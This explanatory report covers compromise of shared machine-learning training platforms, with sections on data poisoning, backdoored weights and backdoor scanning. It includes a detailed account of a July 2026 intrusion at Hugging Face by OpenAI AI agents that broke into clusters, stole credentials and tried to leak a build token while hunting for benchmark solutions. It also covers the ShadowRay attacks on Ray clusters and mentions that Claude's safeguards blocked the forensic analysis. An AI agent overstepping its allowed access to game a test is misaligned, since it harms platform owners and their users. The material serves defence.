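# Compromise of shared machine-learning training platforms and the contamination of the applications built on them

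## How a shared training platform works and what depends on it

A shared training platform is a set of data stores, schedulers, machines and model stores that several teams or customers use to prepare data and to train, store and serve machine-learning models. Companies run these platforms for their departments, universities run them for research groups, and cloud providers rent them to customers who know nothing about one another. Each team or customer on the platform is called a tenant, and no tenant should be able to affect another's work.

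The models on a platform often depend on one another because a team usually adapts a dataset that colleagues have cleaned or a model that another group has trained. An intruder who can write to the platform may therefore change models and products they never opened by altering a single stored file. Contamination is an unauthorised change that has passed from the platform into a model or application. Whether a break-in leads to contamination depends on what the intruder could write to and which later steps read the altered material.

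### From raw data to a running application

The orchestrator is the software that decides which job runs on which machine and with which permissions. Kubeflow is an open-source example that runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Kubeflow's *Architecture* page lists a component for each step of a model's life. Olmo 3 can illustrate these steps because the Allen Institute for AI published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final versions. However, the institute trained it on a dedicated cluster, so it doesn't illustrate how a platform is shared.

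Raw text, images or records first go into a data store. In Kubeflow, the Spark Operator runs the jobs that clean them, and a feature store, Feast, keeps prepared inputs for reuse. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists separate tools for processing documents and removing duplicates. The team ended with a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a training mix of about 6 trillion. Many people can usually write to the data. The cleaning jobs need write access, as do the engineers who maintain them, and according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, employees, consultants and contractors at many companies all have access to training data.

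Next, an engineer writes the training code and chooses its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model. Kubeflow offers Notebooks for writing code, Katib for testing settings automatically and Trainer for spreading the job over many workers. A worker is a machine or container that runs a job the orchestrator assigns. A container starts from an image, a packaged copy of the libraries and programs the job needs. Anyone who can change the code repository, submit a job or build the image can change what the worker does.

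Workers periodically save a checkpoint, the state of the model so far. Large runs crash, and a job that resumes loads the last checkpoint, so the contents of that file become the starting point for the rest of training. Ettinger and colleagues report that base training of their larger model took roughly 47 days, including resumptions after crashes. Many machines must reach these files at once. AWS's *HyperPod Slurm cluster pre-training tutorial (GPU)*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud, specifies a shared storage location that all the cluster's nodes can reach. Unless the operator divides that storage by tenant or by job, a worker that can save its own checkpoint may be able to overwrite another job's.

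After training, the team tests the model and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned, to a model registry. Other teams fetch approved models and versions from there. AWS's *ML lifecycle architecture diagram* assigns version control and lineage tracking (recording each model's ancestry) to the registry. Many people read from a registry, but few need to write to it. An automated release job often does the writing, and anyone with its credentials can publish under a trusted model's name.

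Another team then repeats the cycle on a smaller scale, fetching the base model and training it further on the team's own examples. This is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one) all produce derived models. Those derived from the Olmo 3 base models include Think, which reasons step by step before answering; Instruct, for chat and function calling; and RL-Zero, a research series. Each fine-tuning job has its own data, code and checkpoints, and its own set of people who can write to them.

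Finally, a serving component (KServe in Kubeflow) loads the weights and answers requests from an application. Data from the application may then be used for further training. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of brain-computer interface security, describes retraining pipelines that use new user data to adapt a model to each person. In such a design, users supply part of the next training set. Kubeflow Pipelines runs the whole sequence, so it can usually start jobs with write access to most of the stores involved.

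Laboratories use different tools but follow the steps in nearly the same order. Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of models. Its *SmolLM3*, an account of a smaller model, lists datatrove for data processing, nanotron for training and lighteval for evaluation.

### Why organisations share the parts

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the training, are expensive and easy to leave idle. Ettinger and colleagues needed 1,024 of them for about 56 days to train and evaluate a Think model, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. *DeepShare* (2026), a paper on job scheduling, cites production studies in which clusters used only 25 to 52 per cent of their GPU capacity. It also reports that a university cluster of 219 GPUs, split into 12 virtual clusters with fixed monthly quotas, averaged 19.8 per cent GPU use over a week, even while jobs waited behind quota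 limits.

One week at one university is weak evidence about industry, but groups in general submit work in bursts, and machines reserved for one group sit idle in between. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes the extreme case, a cluster with a single tenant. Nobody queued, but the machines idled between training peaks, and the paper suggests filling the gaps with lighter jobs from other tenants, provided the tenants are isolated from each other.

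Sharing finished models saves more. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) advises teams to check first whether prompting or fine-tuning an existing model would be enough. According to the playbook, even a very large fine-tuning run of 1 trillion tokens costs less than training from scratch on 10 trillion or more. In the Olmo 3 schedule, the base model took 47 days to train and everything after it took about 9, so a team that starts from the finished base avoids most of the training time.

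Shared platforms also centralize data preparation and working environments. A case study by TWIML, a publisher on machine learning, describes how Airbnb kept its engineers from each rebuilding the same parts by giving them a library of over 100 ready-made data transformations and a centrally managed notebook service for many tenants.

### An early statement of the concern

Lohn (2021) examined the security risks of this habit in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He compared public datasets, pretrained models and programming libraries to a shared well, and argued that contamination in these resources could spread to the products built with them. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, Herpig (2020) had already set out to define the machine-learning supply chain.

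Lohn illustrated the scale with Google Translate, whose engineers found they could replace 500,000 lines of code with 500. The 500 lines were enough because they relied on TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines, and on the stores of data and computation behind it. He also sketched the supply chain of a hypothetical language model, which included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Hugging Face alone had almost a thousand contributors.

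He also found that machine-learning libraries generally did not check the digest of a downloaded dataset or model. A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Libraries that did check often used MD5, a broken method that lets an attacker prepare a good file and a malicious one with the same digest.

The real attacks described in the brief involved ordinary software, such as the unauthorised code that Juniper Networks discovered in its firewalls, while the poisoned models came from researchers' demonstrations. Lohn conceded that it was difficult to know exactly how serious the risk was. He had found only one competition for detecting tampered pretrained models, run by the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, and it then used only the simplest image models. Five years later, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026)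 calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets increasingly practical.

The shared resources Lohn described were public and open to contributors. Applications built on a company's private platform depend on it in the same way, and an intruder with write access can alter it without persuading anyone to accept a contribution.

### Four things an intruder can change

Anyone with write access to the data store can poison the training data, which means altering it so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. In Lohn's simplest example, a data collector relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. The change has no effect until someone trains a model on the altered records. After that, restoring the data does not remove the fault from the model.

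An intruder who can change training code or settings can spoil a model without corrupting any record in the data store. The intruder might change the rule that filters documents, the learning rate, or the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The result can be a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The change can also simply make the model perform worse than it should, and the team may blame its own method.

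An intruder with access to the registry can replace or edit finished weights without a training run on the victim's side. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) divides supply-chain threats into 22 types, including malicious adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model), trojans that enter through merging, and manipulation of snapshots or shards (the pieces into which engineers split large files). Comparing the file with an earlier digest exposes the change unless the intruder could also rewrite the digest, a problem that signatures address.

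An intruder can do the most by compromising the software on the workers. *(A)iSpy* (2026) examines a malicious extension to a runtime, the program that executes a model. Runtimes such as PyTorch and ONNX Runtime let outside packages take part in optimising and running models, and a developer may install one hoping to make a model faster. A malicious extension can operate even when the stored data, training code and weights all pass inspection. Workers also read the training data and write the checkpoints, so an intruder who controls their software can often alter both.

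*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which a malicious developer takes a harmless model, modifies its metadata and its wrapper (the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs), and uploads the bundle again with the weights unchanged. Users then get different behaviour, even though the digest of the weights still matches the original. For a defender, this counts as a software compromise, because checking the weights alone would find nothing.

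### Malicious code and learned behaviour

People use the word "poisoned" for two quite different model files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates them clearly.

An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file or its metadata. Some checkpoint formats allow stored instructions to run when the file is loaded, so the code may steal passwords from the machine that opens the file or give the attacker control of it. The model's answers can still be good. Malware scanners are the first defence, and Microsoft offers such scanning for prominent models in its catalogue.

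A backdoor, by contrast, consists of ordinary weights. It contains no code, so malware scanners do not look for it, and loading the file does not harm the machine. The harm comes later, through the model's output, and may also come through the output of models fine-tuned from it, since fine-tuning starts from the same weights. Code hidden in a file does not carry over in this way, because fine-tuning writes a new file. The code gets into the new file only if it has already taken over the worker that writes it.

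Microsoft's research scanner looks for backdoors by prompting a model to repeat fragments of its memorised training data. It then picks out suspicious strings and scores each one for signs of a trigger. Signs include the model attending to the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becoming nearly fixed. Microsoft reports a low rate of false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the model's weights. It works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds, so a negative result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

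### Reach

The reach of an artifact (anything a pipeline stores and a later step uses) is the set of models and applications that a change to it could affect. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2023) provides notation to define this precisely. Each asset *a*, whether a dataset, model or application, has a set *D(a)* of the assets needed to build it. A model or application *y* is within reach of *x* if *D(y)* contains *x* or something that depends on *x*, directly or indirectly.

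A small example platform trains two base models, B1 and B2, on corpus C. Four fine-tuned models, F1 to F4, come from B1, and two more, F5 and F6, come from B2. Each fine-tuned model serves two applications.

| Altered artifact | Models downstream of it | Applications within reach |
|---|---|---|
| C | B1, B2, F1 to F6 | 12 |
| B1 | F1 to F4 | 8 |
| B2 | F5, F6 | 4 |
| F1 | none | 2 |

Real graphs have this shape but are less even. Olmo 3 has one pretraining mix, two sizes of base model and several variants of each. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from two of those 18. A defender with time to check only a few files would start with those two.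 Some families on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations.

These counts include only the relations that developers logged and omit private models and most applications, so the true reach of a popular base model is unknown and probably larger. Merged models also make the counts harder to add up. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent, and assumes that no intermediate model is missing, but a merged model has at least two parents. If someone merged F4 with F5, applications built on the result would depend on both B1 and B2, so adding the totals for B1 and B2 would count those applications twice.

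A graph of datasets and models also omits the workers. If one compromised worker fine-tuned both F4 and F5, the attacker could contaminate four applications, even though the two models' only common ancestor is C, which nobody touched. An investigator needs a record of which worker ran each job to find this connection.

Reach covers everything a change could affect, but several things can stop the change from spreading. If the intruder alters C after B1 and B2 have finished training, none of the 12 applications changes until somebody trains again. Teams may also be using older copies. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) downloaded its open models at the default version, which means whatever was current that day, and recorded a snapshot hash, a kind of digest, for each. A later change on the site would not alter those copies, though a change made just before the download would have been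 included.

Altered data may never enter training. The Olmo 3 pool held 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion, so at least a third of the pool went unused. Altered records that do enter may be too few to affect what the model learns, and later fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor or leave it intact. Even an intact backdoor does nothing in an application whose users never enter the trigger, and one that makes a model write insecure code matters little in a product that sorts customer reviews. After a change to C, an investigator therefore has 12 applications to examine, and none, some or all of them may misbehave.

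## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder spent about two and a half days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, whose public model collection is known as the Hub. The intruder took over machines, gained administrator rights on several clusters and obtained write access to the company's source code. The record shows in unusual detail how an ordinary upload can lead to the ability to change shared artifacts. Hugging Face found no altered public models afterwards, but it is harder to say how sure anyone can be that no contamination followed.

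The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and they were searching for its solutions.

### How much depends on the Hub

*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the Hub on 28 February 2026. A repository holds a model's files and their version history. Most matter to almost nobody except their owners, but a few matter to many people.

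*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hub's download records, found that 2,875 models, about 0.15 per cent of the 1.88 million then on the site, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day to keep automatic processes from inflating the totals. They also set aside models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models that accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

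*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the same 49.6 per cent but attributes it to the 200 most downloaded models. The two statements cannot both be true of the same set of downloads, and the identical percentage looks like a mistake in one of them. The study's figure is safer to use because the researchers explain how they counted.

The commentator Friedman also found steep concentration in a snapshot from 9 July 2026, the day the agents' campaign began. His *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers only the 3,000 most downloaded models. The top 100 took 53.4 per cent of those models' downloads, and one model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, took 9.1 per cent. Those shares would be smaller if he had included the rest of the site, so his count cannot be used to choose between 200 and 2,875.

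These figures describe how downloads are spread within the Hub, not the Hub's share of model downloads worldwide. Downloads also do not correspond directly to use in applications, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated test downloads the same files every night. Still, an intruder who could alter a few thousand well-chosen repositories out of more than two and a half million could affect about half of downloads from the Hub.

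### The length of the campaign and the time inside

Hugging Face published two accounts of the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, and the full technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the report's summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The report dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 108 hours later. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Hugging Face's animated replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

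The agents spent the first day of those 108 hours getting a base on other people's machines. They were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to an extract from the technical report reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Counting back from the last action places their entry in the early hours of 11 July.

The daily totals fit this. They come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed account of the report by the technology company noze.

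| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Gaining an outside base and building a control channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over machines and clusters, entering the company network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, exploring the network, reaching source control |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, removing traces |

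About 72 per cent of the actions took place in the last three days, and the busiest day was the third of five, a Saturday. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and an intense final day, a pattern that the daily counts do not support. It takes this account from a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

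### From an uploaded dataset to the whole cluster

When someone uploads a dataset to the Hub, a worker reads its configuration, which specifies where the data are and how to load them, and converts the contents. The agents uploaded a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the worker's own disk. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for the security firm SecureLayer7, Hatagale uses the technical report to explain why the platform's filter didn't stop this. The filter checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones, and it had already blocked an attempt to make the worker fetch from a forbidden address. It didn't apply to the path to a local file because that isn't a web address.

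The worker returned its source code and its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which included passwords and access tokens. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure had described both routes into the worker as ways of running code, but according to the later report, this route only allowed files to be read. Preventing every upload from executing code would therefore not have protected the worker's credentials.

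The other route let the agents run their own programs in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. One field in a dataset's configuration should have held plain data, but the software treated its contents as a template and carried out the instructions inside it.

Someone who controls a worker that handles uploads from many tenants could alter the converted copies of other people's datasets, and anyone who trained on those copies would train on the altered data. Hugging Face reports no change to any other tenant's data. The agents instead explored the worker, installed a small program that fetched others, and used the conversion service, through which they had entered, to send the output back to themselves. They saved the output in datasets they controlled and read those through the Hub's public interface.

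The agents next moved from the pod to the machine running it. Cloud providers run a metadata service that gives each machine temporary credentials, and pods at Hugging Face could reach it. The agents could use the machine's credentials to pose as that machine when they contacted the cluster. They also exploited a storage driver's role, which had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. No policy blocked pods with full control of their host, so the agents created one with the host's entire file system attached.

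Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a company blog post that gives the time of each stage, dates that step to 19:53 UTC on 11 July. The agents went on to control eleven machines this way. Hatagale notes that the pods recreated themselves, so deleting them would not have been enough. A rule against such pods would have stopped this step, but perhaps not the intrusion. The security company HiddenLayer, which studied files the agents left behind, found three independent routes to full control of a host.

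An intruder with full control of a machine also controls every container running on it, and can read the data those containers are processing and change their software in memory. According to the published accounts, the agents used this control to collect credentials and keep their access.

At 19:59 they used a password taken from the worker's settings to enter the internal database of the service that answers search queries about datasets. They read operational records of those queries. They never wrote to the database, according to noze's account, and network logs rule out bulk copying.

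At 20:23 the agents read a single stored secret that contained 136 production keys. One of the keys could be used to add machines to the company's virtual private network (VPN), and at 21:23 the agents used it to enrol a machine they had taken over. They enrolled short-lived machines of their own during the following night, and enrolments over the whole campaign reached 181. These machines looked like company devices on the network, so the agents could send requests to internal systems that were closed to the internet. They also sent traffic out through Hugging Face's own exit points.

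They also found a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. Until the company replaces that key, anyone who holds it can make new valid tokens, even after the stolen ones expire or are revoked. Cancelling only the tokens known to be stolen would therefore have failed.

The agents made their largest gain at 22:43, when Hatagale reports that they became administrators of two clusters within one second. They used a credential they had found among the 136 keys. It was the single shared credential for an internal connector that gave Hugging Face staff and services access to the company's clusters. The company had also mistakenly bound it to a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. The agents gained this access less than three hours after taking over the first machine and about thirteen hours after first running code in the worker.

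A Kubernetes administrator can start, change or delete any job in the cluster and read any secret stored there. On a cluster that trains or serves models, an administrator can therefore replace training code, swap a checkpoint or load different weights into a running application. The agents instead looked for information, and HiddenLayer recovered a tool that searched an entire cluster for the names of the benchmark and the group behind its grading service.

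Separate credentials for each cluster, or a connector with restricted rights, would have contained the damage at this stage, and neither requires new technology. In the extract skybrian reproduces, Hugging Face lists its weaknesses as unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The company concedes that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws.

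The access rules on the Amazon cloud account did hold. On 12 July, between 06:50 and 14:31, the agents tried to reach managed databases with stolen credentials for the cloud. They also listed the account's contents. According to Hatagale, they sent every destructive request in a test mode, which reports whether an action would be permitted without carrying it out, and the access rules blocked every real attempt to change something. He interprets the test mode as restraint, but a careful intruder would also use it to map permissions. The blocked attempts are therefore better evidence that the account stayed unchanged.

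### Write access to the source code

At 23:08 on 12 July, the agents reached source control, the system that stores the company's code and its change history. They created an access token for Hugging Face's automated integration with GitHub, a code-hosting service. The token let them change files and open pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project.

They had seen how to do this earlier. HiddenLayer's files included a copy of 55 configuration objects from a cluster, which showed how the integration created tokens and which permissions the tokens carried. The last file in the collection dates from 01:38 that morning, so they stole the instructions at least 21 hours before using them. Replacing the integration's credentials in that time would have blocked this method.

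This access gave the agents their clearest path to applications outside the company. Hugging Face publishes programming libraries and container images that other organisations use to train and run models. Malicious code in a release could have run on the machines of everyone who installed it, without the attacker having to change any model on the Hub. The extent of the danger depends on which repositories the integration covered and whether a second person had to approve changes to them.

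The agents opened a pull request to test the company's build system. Hatagale describes the change as an attempt to make a build machine reveal its access token. Hugging Face reports that its review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to the build workflows. The two statements look contradictory because a pull request normally contains at least one commit, which is a recorded change to the code.

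The pull request need not contradict the finding. Opening a pull request leaves the main code unchanged until somebody merges it. A user with the right permission can open one from an existing branch, which adds neither a commit nor a branch. If the agents did this, the finding is true even on the strictest reading. If they added a commit on a temporary branch or in a separate copy, the finding can only refer to the code from which Hugging Face builds its products. In either case nobody merged the pull request, and Hatagale concludes that the write access was real but nothing shipped.

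An unmerged pull request can still do harm because many projects automatically build and test proposed code before a person looks at it, on machines that may hold credentials for publishing software. The agents were trying to exploit this. Hatagale reports that the attempt failed, and the state of the published packages gives that some support.

### What Hugging Face found

According to the technical report, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks of hacking ability. Hugging Face seems to have softened its description of these datasets. In the extract on skybrian's page, apparently the older version, it describes them as holding the benchmarks' challenge solutions. In the passage Schneier quotes, it writes only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions.

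The Cloud Security Alliance counted three partial datasets of CyberGym solutions, all from one private repository. The agents may have opened five datasets and copied parts of three, though this is not in any account. Five is the better figure because it comes from the company that holds the logs. Hatagale counts 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3 per cent of the agents' total.

Hugging Face reports no contamination in any of the artifacts that could spread it further. The grounds it gives differ by type of artifact.

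| Artifact | Reported finding | Reported grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Published container images and packages | Unaltered | Digests match the expected values |
| Source code and build workflows | No unauthorised changes | The company's own review |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications) | No evidence of tampering | No method described in the disclosure or in noze's account |

### How far the assurance goes

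A matching digest is strong evidence that an image Hugging Face built in June was not tampered with, provided the agents could not also rewrite the recorded digest. A match is weaker evidence for an image built between 11 and 13 July, because an intruder who controlled the build machine could have inserted malicious code during the build. The system would then have recorded the malicious image's digest as the expected one.

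The source control review covers part of that gap, since it found no change to the code or build instructions. It would not detect a build machine that departed from those instructions, but this is a problem only if builds ran on machines the agents controlled. Hugging Face could determine whether any image from those days was affected by rebuilding it on a clean machine and comparing the results.

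HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analyses 510 files from two public repositories on the Hub that the agents used for storage. The files record, among other things, a change to a container image, and HiddenLayer could not determine the purpose of the change. This does not contradict the digest comparison, which covers published images, because the altered image may have been an internal one or one of the agents' own. But it does mean that matching digests for the published images do not show that the agents left every image unaltered.

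The evidence that the models were not altered is weaker. No one has described comparing the model files with earlier digests, as Hugging Face did for its packages. The company may have concluded from its logs that the agents never wrote to the models, or from its permissions that they could not. Either would be a reasonable basis, and the agents' apparent purpose also makes tampering unlikely, since altered weights would not have helped them pass a test. But reasoning from purpose would not rule out tampering by an intruder who came to plant a backdoor, and HiddenLayer warns against relying on it here. The toolkit included programs for searching disk backups and machine start-up logs, and HiddenLayer saw nothing in the files to distinguish it from the toolkit of an attacker with much wider aims.

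The 17,600 actions are those that Hugging Face could recover, partly from its own systems and partly from records the agents had left on an outside machine, so any conclusion drawn from them depends on how complete those logs are. The agents had also split up and encrypted much of their traffic. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems again.

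The investigators needed decryption to find most of the stolen secrets, because a plain search of the logs had turned up only a quarter of them. Had they stopped there, they would have had no reason to replace the others, any of which could have let somebody back in. Hugging Face says the investigators deciphered most of the agents' encrypted programs and messages, so some remain unread.

Other people could also have used the credentials. The two storage repositories were open to anyone, and HiddenLayer found working credentials in them. One, which gave access to Amazon's cloud, was issued at 18:01 on 11 July and remained valid until 00:13. The agents posted it two to three hours after it was issued, which left a stranger three or four hours to use it. A database password in the same files had no expiry date. A stranger's actions would not appear in the agents' records and could be found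 only in Hugging Face's own logs. No published account reports that anyone else used the credentials.

Almost all of these findings come from Hugging Face. The company had hired outside forensic specialists by 16 July and reported the incident to the police, and OpenAI said it was helping with the clean-up. Neither the specialists nor OpenAI are independent, because the specialists work for Hugging Face and OpenAI ran the agents. noze's assessment of the technical report lists independent forensic confirmation as still missing.

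HiddenLayer's account is the closest to an independent one. The company collected its files from public sources without help from either company involved, and they match Hugging Face's account of the search for test solutions and the escalation through the cluster. However, the files cover less than nine hours and only the traffic that passed through two repositories. Many are encrypted, and none shows how the agents got in. HiddenLayer did not examine the models on the Hub and could not have ruled out tampering with them from these files.

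Outsiders could check the models for changes by comparing copies downloaded before 9 July with the same versions on the Hub today. Many organisations hold such copies, and some recorded a hash for each, as *Answering in the User's Variety* did for the models it tested. The comparison would not rely on any record the agents could have reached. Downloads are so concentrated that checking 2,875 models would cover about half of them. The check would miss any backdoor added before the copies were made.

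### Repairs

By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents from its clusters and rebuilt the machines they had taken over. It had revoked the credentials it knew to be affected and begun replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. According to noze, the company has since blocked pods across the cluster from reaching the cloud metadata service, which removes the step that led from the worker to the machine.

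The alarm system also needed repair. Several security tools had detected the agents, and noze attributes the alarm's failure to the signals not being connected. Hatagale thinks the software did combine them into a recognisable attack, but did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the engineer on duty. The agents had done most of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since ensured that a severe alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This repair fits Hatagale's explanation better than noze's.

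The same route may not be closed for good. Hugging Face's list of 16 July does not include giving each cluster its own connector credential, which Hatagale recommends to fix the flaw that gave the agents administrator rights, though the company may have made this change without announcing it. On 31 July, HiddenLayer wrote that it considered the incident contained, but it had still thought it necessary to report every credential in its files to the affected party, including the database password, which would work until somebody replaced it.

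As a precaution, Hugging Face also asked its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The technical report later found that the agents had read no customer records beyond the search data. A user's token can carry permission to write to that user's models, and a change made with a stolen token would appear in the repository's history as an ordinary update by the owner.

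## Hijacked Ray clusters, 2023 to 2026

Ray is an open-source orchestrator that spreads Python programs over many machines. For years its job interface accepted work from anyone who could reach it, so an intruder who finds a Ray cluster open to the internet can run code on all of its machines almost at once. Criminals have exploited this since 2023, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. By comparison, at Hugging Face the agents took about thirteen hours to get from first running code in a worker to controlling two clusters.

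### What permission to submit a job allows

Teams use Ray to prepare data and to train and serve models, on anything from one machine to thousands. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, which announced the project's move to a new host, reports more than 237 million downloads.

A developer submits a job by sending Ray a command. Ray runs it on a machine in the cluster, and the program can then use Ray to start more work on other machines. The command can be unrelated to machine learning. According to *Security*, Ray's guidance for operators, Ray runs the installation of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) the same way it runs a tuning experiment.

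Ray can run several jobs on a cluster at once, but it doesn't isolate them, and it has no controls over what each developer may do. Anyone allowed to submit a small evaluation job can therefore run code on the machines training another team's model. If those machines can write to the team's datasets or checkpoints, the evaluation job may be able to as well.

### A flaw that the developers dispute

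The security firm Bishop Fox reported the open job interface in 2023, and it was listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), describes how a remote attacker can run any code through the interface, which required no password or token. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, Bishop Fox warned that an intruder could obtain any data, scripts or files stored in a cluster. On a cluster in Amazon's cloud, the intruder might also obtain powerful credentials for the cloud account.

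The database entry is labeled "Disputed". Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, explained its objection two days after the entry appeared, in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed the other four flaws but did not consider the missing authentication a flaw. It argued that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so outsiders should be kept out by the network around the cluster. Anyscale also feared that users would rely too much on a built-in check and neglect network security. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of protection.

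Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, an investigation for the security company Oligo, object that many users put their clusters on the internet despite the warning. Because the developers disputed the flaw, they released no patch for it, so a company that kept all its software up to date could still be running an open interface. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in raising the alarm, but neither side disputes how the interface behaved.

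Requiring a token would have stopped a stranger's first request to an exposed Ray cluster. Both campaigns that Oligo uncovered began with such a request, which the warning in the documentation did not stop. Anyscale was right, however, that authentication would not isolate the jobs on a cluster from one another.

### The two ShadowRay campaigns

*CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, dates the first attacks to September 2023, before the flaw was public. Oligo revealed the attacks in March 2024 and named the campaign ShadowRay. The attackers ran cryptocurrency-mining programs, stole secrets and copied data from running AI workloads.

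In early November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz found a second campaign, by different attackers who used the name IronErn440. It may have been running since September 2024. The attackers first sent a small test job to many addresses. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a server the attackers were watching, so they learned which clusters they could get into. Further jobs measured the cluster's processors and looked for GPUs. When a job failed, the attackers could read the error messages in Ray's own job history and correct their code. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of that code, judging by its comments and structure.

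The attackers' program spread through a cluster by getting a list of all working machines from Ray and submitting a copy of the attack to each one. It did this with the scheduling feature that developers use to place work on a particular machine, so the attackers did not need a second flaw or separate passwords for the machines.

They also tried to avoid notice by limiting their code to about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors and naming its processes after ordinary system services. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use, which Lumelsky and Elbaz took as a sign of a hidden miner. The hijacked machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-hosting service, and some searched the internet for more open Ray clusters. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved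 to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

### Exposed servers and hijacked servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in one part of their account and more than 200,000 in another. The figures come from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and include some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz had confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, and give no total for the hijacked ones.

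Later accounts present the number of exposed servers as a measure of the attackers' activity. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes ShadowRay as a campaign in which more than 230,000 exposed servers "were scanned", but that figure is a count of servers visible on Shodan.

The growth in exposure is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the new figure with "the few thousand" of their first investigation, but a caption in the same account describes 200,000 as a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number near 20,000. For the first campaign, they report thousands of compromised servers in one passage but thousands of merely exposed servers in another. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198* lists about 2,100 instances vulnerable to a newer Ray flaw but gives no counting method. None of these figures can be used as an estimate of the number of hijacked clusters.

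Even a good count of hijacked servers would understate the number of machines involved, because one exposed dashboard can control a whole cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a hijacked cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

### What the intruders did and what they could have altered

The evidence for mining in the second campaign is strong because Lumelsky and Elbaz watched the programs run and followed the payments. They also report that the attackers stole database credentials from the settings of Ray jobs. The credentials gave full control of a database behind a live application. The attackers used some clusters to flood websites with traffic.

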